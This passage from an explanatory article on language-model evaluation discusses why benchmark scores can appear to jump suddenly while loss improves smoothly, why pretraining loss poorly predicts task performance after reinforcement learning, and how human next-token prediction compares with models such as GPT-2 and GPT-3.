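| 0.05 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% hardly changes the score, while raising it from 90% to 98% adds 47 points. A chart of the last column would suggest that the ability appeared suddenly, although the model had been improving all along.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. If a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong option 30%, it gets no credit until the right option overtakes the wrong one. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Item Response Scaling Laws* that accuracy can jump while the probability of the right option often improves more predictably. Schaeffer is a co-author. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results also support Schaeffer's argument. One of their models never did better than chance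 on a hard set of science questions, but its loss on the right answers still fell along the predicted curve.

Du and colleagues found jumps in performance that a smoother score did not remove. Their models stayed at chance level on MMLU, on a similar Chinese exam and on two sets of maths problems until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then started to improve. For the two exams, the researchers also plotted a smoother score, the probability of the right option, and it began to rise at about the same point.

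Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. It had begun to fall earlier, but they point out that a lower score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. The score can also fall because a model has become less overconfident. With four options, a model that knows nothing averages 1.5 if it puts 100% on one option at random, but 0.75 if it puts 25% on each.

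The exam format alone doesn't seem to explain the delay, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the other tests are harder. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their study because it depends on their training text and tokeniser.

Scoring therefore explains some sudden jumps but probably not all of them. Whether or not scoring explains a jump, a forecaster can't predict it by extending a line from models that all score at chance level. A smoother measure, such as loss per token, helps only if the forecaster also knows what value the task requires. In the table, a loss of 0.22 is most of the way from 0.69 to zero, but the model still gets nine in ten answers wrong.

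### Better answers without lower loss

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of good predictions. The two goals can conflict. Suppose 60% of forum posts about a puzzle give the right answer and the rest all give the same wrong one. The model that best predicts these posts gives the right answer a probability of 60% and has an average loss of 0.67 nats. A model that has learned to solve the puzzle, and gives the right answer a probability of 99% and the wrong one 1%, has a loss of 1.85 nats on the same posts. The second model is more useful to anyone who wants the solution, although its loss is nearly three times as high.

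A model's pretraining loss is measured before any later training, so it can't reflect what the model learns from that training. Measuring the loss again afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues left models with further training out of their main comparison because that training makes them predict answers to requests rather than text in general. This may be one reason why ranking Patel and colleagues' reasoning models by loss worked so badly, although their study didn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from differences in pretraining.

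A model's pretraining loss also doesn't change when the model spends longer on a problem, but its score can. With the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.

Extra attempts can also raise a model's score without changing its loss. Suppose a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, and a model's chance of being right on each attempt is 10% for half the questions in a test and 0.1% for the other half. It would solve about 5% of the questions with one attempt each, 55% with 100 attempts and 82% with 1,000. The user benefits only if they have a way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that checks proofs.

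Predicting text is also easier than writing it in one respect. When researchers measure loss, the model sees the real text before each token, including any clever step the author has just taken. Patel and colleagues suggest that a model may give high probabilities to the crucial steps of a solution once they are in front of it, even if it couldn't have solved the problem. When the model writes its own answer, it has to find those steps itself. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a model can be better than people at predicting the next token and still be poor at planning.

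### How well people predict text

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon measured how well people predict text. He asked them to guess an unfamiliar text one letter at a time, and counted how many guesses they needed to get each letter right. A guesser's identical twin, who always guessed in the same way, could reconstruct the text from these counts, so the counts contain the same information as the text. They are easier to compress, however, because most of them are 1.

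Shannon used 26 letters and a space, which would each carry 4.75 bits of information if all 27 symbols were equally likely. From the counts, he estimated that English carries about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter when the reader knows the previous 100 letters. This range can't be fairly compared with the 0.69 and 0.72 bits per byte of the example models above, even though both figures fall within it. Real text also contains capitals, punctuation and numbers, and a fair comparison would require the people and the models to predict the same passages.

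Later comparisons were worse. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced a claim that people have a perplexity of about 12 on English text, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. The figure of 12 was extrapolated from an earlier study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. Researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of a few weak models, then extended it far beyond those models to the rating for human writing.

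Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments, both with text from ordinary web pages. In the first, 60 people repeatedly guessed the next token and saw the right one after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56% right on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, beat every person. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses scored between 26 and 32%.

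Tokens are an unfamiliar unit for people, who don't normally think about where a word might split. The researchers left out invisible tokens that players couldn't enter, such as line breaks. When they counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of that was because tokens are awkward for people, since the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

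The second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can give probabilities for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one that a small version of GPT-2 had generated. They rated how likely each token was to be the real one, choosing from 11 levels that ranged from 1% to 99%.

Such comparisons are enough to work out a probability. If there were only three possible tokens, and a person thought the second was half as likely as the first and the third a quarter as likely, the first would have a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. Shlegeris and colleagues couldn't ask about every token, so they asked about a sample of likely ones and weighted the answers to represent the rest. From 1,640 comparisons, they concluded that people were worse than the small GPT-2 (117 million parameters).

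This second result is less certain than the first. The method tends to make any predictor look better than it is, which would strengthen the conclusion. But it gives worse scores to people who are bad at judging probabilities. Someone who says 99% whenever the right figure is 90% has an average loss of 0.47 nats instead of 0.33, even if they know just as much about the text. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand, and the 11 levels limited how precise their answers could be.

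The first experiment doesn't have these problems, and an earlier study that Shlegeris and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. Its participants guessed the next word in a podcast transcript. The combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

People still wrote much better than these models. A writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to judge how likely every continuation is, including odd spellings, obscure names and clichés. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that models may predict text better than people partly because they store more general knowledge.

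If we divided these results by the human score, as researchers do for Atari games, GPT-3 would get 193% and GPT-2 would get 129%, since random guessing among 50,000 tokens scores almost zero. Using loss instead of accuracy would add another problem, because a random guesser's loss is about 10.8 nats and almost any model covers most of the distance from there to zero. Shlegeris and colleagues report perplexities that correspond to losses of 3.4 nats for GPT-Neo-125M and 2.5 for GPT-J, which has 48 times as many parameters. If people had a loss of 4 nats on the same text, the two models would score 109% and 122%.

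Both would therefore count as superhuman, with little difference between them. GPT-2 would too, although METR later gave it a time horizon of 2 seconds.
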